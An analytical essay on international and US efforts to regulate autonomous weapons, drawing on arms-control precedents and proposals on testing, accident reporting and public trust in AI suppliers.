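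Negotiators have deleted, restored and again deleted the wording that matters most for weapon safety. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) complained that negotiators had deleted a call for weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The July draft again included requirements of this kind, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). On the last day of talks in September, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text and had "predictable" and "reliable" removed, along with a requirement that a person review AI-identified targets before an attack. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) takes this account from The Washington Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks.

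The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, so the Americans were resisting an international commitment close to their existing policy. One possible reason is that a treaty is harder to change than a directive, which a government can rewrite at will, as Trump has ordered the Pentagon to do.

Even the weakened text is a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The ICRC had said the same of the stronger July draft, but objected that the draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not risk killing civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and terrorists would acquire them.

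Its other proposal is to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which remain military objects throughout the day. This would prevent drones from attacking civilian objects that were lawful targets earlier but no longer are. For example, a civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but it may be full of schoolchildren when a drone finds it in the afternoon.

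### Gas, germs and blinding lasers

Governments have banned weapons before, and the results depended heavily on how useful the weapons were. In 1899 the main European powers agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poison gas. When Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, it used cylinders instead of shells and claimed it had kept its word. A 1925 ban covered any use of gas in war but not possession, and many countries reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it. Italy then used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate on the same scale. Britain and Germany had large stocks in the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield.

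Gas was also a disappointing weapon. Soldiers had masks, the wind could change, and an army that used gas had to fight in protective clothing too. That made it easier for states to agree in 1993 to ban possession and let international inspectors into chemical plants. By 2023 the member states had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. The ban has still failed at times. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons.

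Countries can secretly break an arms treaty that has no inspections, as happened with biological weapons. The 1972 treaty bans possession, but its members never agreed on a way to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme to tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory, but Russia did not admit it until 1992.

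The ban on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995 under the same convention that governs the Geneva talks, seems to have held best. Governments agreed to it before any army depended on the weapon, and there is no confirmed case of an army breaking it in war. Governments gave up very little, because the ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and they have many other ways to stop enemy soldiers.

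Armies would find autonomy much harder to give up than blinding lasers. If software at least doubles the share of drones that hit their targets, as reports from Ukraine suggest, a ban on all autonomous weapons would put armies at a serious disadvantage. The precedents are more encouraging for a narrow ban, for example on weapons that target people. Armies could still use autonomous drones against tanks and radars.

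### Checking what the software does

Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons. Inspectors can test a sample from a chemical plant for substances that have hardly any peaceful use. But the same drone can wait for human approval or attack by itself, depending on its software, and rivals are unlikely to share the code. Biological weapons pose a similar problem because the same laboratory equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

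A treaty requiring drones to keep a working link to a person could be partly checked by examining wreckage after an attack. Russian drones recovered around Zaporizhzhia, for example, had no antennas and carried unencrypted data. Armies could hide violations by encrypting the software or fitting an antenna the drone doesn't need. They would also have a reason to reject the rule, since jamming can break the link.

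Violations of a ban on hunting people might leave clearer evidence. If drones with no radio link kept killing soldiers far from any vehicle or building, investigators would have good reason to suspect a violation. They would find out only after people had died, but an army that expects to be caught has some reason to hold back. This check would still be weaker than the system for chemical weapons.

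### A treaty without the military powers

Many campaigners have given up on the convention. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue elsewhere. One option is the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among those opposed. But a government gives up little by voting for a resolution. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention, just over half, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.

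Supporters of a landmine ban took this route in the 1990s. When the same convention produced only weak limits, Canada and others negotiated a treaty outside it. More than 160 countries eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty still led its members to destroy tens of millions of mines, and it made mines disreputable enough that some non-members used or exported fewer. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack.

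A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could slow their spread, especially if it bound countries that make drones for export. It would do little to ease the fear that the United States and China have of each other. Members with a dangerous neighbour might also leave when the treaty began to put them at a military disadvantage.

### The case for smaller steps

Scharre told Rodriguez that a total ban is unrealistic because the military incentives are too strong. In his view, "the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield." He prefers specific rules, including some military equivalent of the stock market's circuit breakers, although he admitted there is no good way to do this yet.

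Campaigners for a ban reply that more testing only makes a weapon better at what it is designed to do, which doesn't help if it is designed to kill everyone who fits a certain description. They also argue that waiting makes a ban harder, since an army that has reorganised itself around a weapon won't want to give it up. The history of blinding lasers supports this second argument, because states banned them before armies came to rely on them.

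Scharre's approach better addresses the risk to weapon safety, because it deals with hurried testing and unwanted clashes. Campaigners have the stronger case on cheap weapons that could spread to terrorists. Governments could pursue both approaches, and much of the Geneva draft consists of practical limits that Scharre might accept. But he may be too hopeful about how much easier small steps are, given that the United States and Russia objected to the word "reliable" in a document with no legal force.

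Shared testing standards are the most direct remedy for skipped tests. Two armies might agree not to field a targeting program until it had been tested with smoke, snow, decoys and crowds of civilians. Each would gain if the other complied, but neither could see the other's results. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that includes commitments on testing, and more than 50 states endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. A standard is therefore most likely to work among allies, who have little reason to race each other. It could still reduce accidents there, because allies fight side by side and sometimes fire on each other by mistake, as when a Patriot battery shot down an allied aircraft in 2003.

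### Hotlines and warnings

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders could exchange messages. A call between leaders can't stop a clash that lasts 40 seconds, but it can help in the hours afterwards, when each government is deciding whether the other meant to attack. It can only help if the other side takes the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

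A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea may be a better model. Their warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed on signals to announce their manoeuvres, promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and met every year to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the agreement stayed in force for the rest of the Cold War. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed something similar for autonomous ships and aircraft. Navies might mark uncrewed vessels, say how close others can safely come, and keep armed drones out of certain waters.

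Such rules would be fairly easy to check, since each side could watch how the other's vessels behaved without needing to see their code. But the rules are meant to prevent mistakes, and they would do little to restrain a government that wanted a conflict.

### Limiting automatic replies

A military can also reduce the risk of a flash war on its own by limiting how its machines return fire. Suppose two navies patrol a strait with armed drones, and each shot from either side provokes two in reply on average. One mistaken shot would lead to two shots, then four, and the tenth reply would be 1,024 shots.

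Now suppose that one navy lets its drones answer only 40% of incoming shots, with a single shot each time, and has them refer the rest to an officer. Each full exchange then multiplies the firing by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. If the other navy's drone fires the mistaken shot, the clash dies out after seven shots on average, even though that navy has changed nothing. In general, the firing dies out as long as the two sides' reply rates multiply to less than one.

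This avoids the problem of inspection, because a navy doesn't need to know what its rival's software does to restrain its own. The limit on the number of attacks in the Geneva draft would work in much the same way. But an enemy that means to attack gets to fire some shots unanswered, so the limit suits peacetime patrols, with officers able to lift it once they know they are at war.

### Reporting accidents

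Militaries tolerate many accidents. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. The article also describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter. Its developers planned 103 tests of a condition in which a descending rotor loses lift, but under schedule pressure they ran only 33. In April 2000, an Osprey crashed because of this condition, killing 19 people.

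The programme's manager blamed the missing tests on a funding deadline, not a rival's aircraft, so an arms-control treaty would not have saved them. Outsiders know about the missing tests because the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, looked into the programme. If armed forces published similar findings about autonomous weapons, other countries could check whether their own weapons had the same fault. Publication would also help address harm to civilians, which an army may otherwise never investigate.

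The main objection to publishing reports of weapon faults is that enemies can read them too. An army could reasonably keep a fault secret until its engineers have fixed it, but without a deadline it may never disclose it. Congress could set a limit, such as one year, and give investigators with security clearances full access in the meantime. The Geneva draft asks only for internal reporting, which helps an army learn from its own mistakes but not from anyone else's.

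### The Senate's rules

The most detailed rules under discussion in the United States are in the annual defence policy bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, they would require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record the data and logic used to select targets. The bill would also write the senior review under Directive 3000.09 into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but still allow it to help with nuclear targeting.

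Two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced most of this language two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. One reason may be that the language doesn't oppose autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed them and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

These rules address causes inside the United States, such as impatient officials and budget deadlines, so they don't depend on what China does. They would also be harder to undo than a directive, which the Pentagon can revise by itself. Records of how a weapon chose its targets would help investigators after an accident, if the records survive the explosion or the weapon transmits them first.

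Two problems could weaken the rules. First, a drone that has lost its radio link can't accept an operator's commands, but officials might still count it as supervised if someone could have stopped it before the jamming began. Second, the committee relies on the Pentagon's testing office to make sure that the weapons work in realistic conditions, and that office may not have enough staff to do the required tests. Hegseth has already halved its staff, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds.

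A committee vote is also an early stage. Both houses of Congress must agree on one text, and the president must sign it. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the provisions have survived. Congress usually finishes the defence policy bill in December. If it does not finish it before the new Congress meets in January, the bill lapses and its supporters must start again.

### Company limits and public trust

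Some measures to protect trust in civilian AI could succeed without making any weapon safer. The best-known measures are limits that companies place on military customers. The users Anthropic gained during its dispute with the Pentagon are some evidence, though far from conclusive, that limits can help a company's reputation. They don't show that limits protect trust in AI as a whole, because another company could supply the software instead and the public would see the same weapon.

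Companies can also abandon their limits. Google's 2018 pledge not to build weapons lasted less than seven years. Breaking a promise under pressure may leave people more cynical than never making it, though nobody seems to have measured this. Limits would last longer if all the large suppliers shared them, but a government could break such an agreement by rewarding the first company to leave it.

### Separating civilian and military products

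A company could instead sell its military software under another name, or through a separate firm with its own models and engineers. In Longoni and colleagues' experiments on welfare software, distrust spread less once people learned that the algorithms came from different contractors. After a scandal over a weapon, a hospital might likewise reassure patients by telling them that its software came from a different company.

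But the reassurance has to be true. Armed forces now buy the general-purpose models that also power consumer chatbots. Giving the same model a new name would deceive the public, and a single leaked contract could expose the deception. Real separation requires training and maintaining two models, which is expensive, and the Pentagon wants the newest commercial models.

Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace campaign to promote civilian uses of nuclear technology. It led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian material into bombs. Nuclear power stayed popular in America for more than 20 years afterwards, though people still feared radiation. The campaign may have contributed to that popularity, but so may the promise of cheap electricity.

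### Disclosure

AI companies and governments could also tell the public what the military uses AI for and who supplies it. People now rely on lawsuits and leaks for this information. Disclosure won't necessarily increase trust, however. Some people who switched to Claude to avoid military AI would presumably have been dismayed to read Anthropic's contract.

Disclosing whose software a weapon uses might still protect the AI field as a whole, since people seem to generalise less from a mistake when they can blame a particular brand. If everyone knew whose software had guided a drone into a crowd, people might direct more of their anger at that company. That would give suppliers a reason to take more care, but an equally strong reason to oppose disclosure.

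All of these conclusions extrapolate from evidence about welfare offices to war. Researchers could cheaply test whether they hold by adding three groups to the experiment on drones and X-ray software. One group would learn the name of the drone's supplier, another would learn that the hospital's software came from an unrelated company, and the third would learn that the supplier had published limits on military use. The new groups would add about 4,700 participants.

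Hospitals can keep a doctor in charge and tell patients so. This option has somewhat better evidence behind it, since human supervision stopped distrust from spreading in the welfare experiments. The doctor would need enough time to disagree with the software, and a radiologist who approves 200 scans an hour has little more chance to do that than an officer with two seconds for each target.
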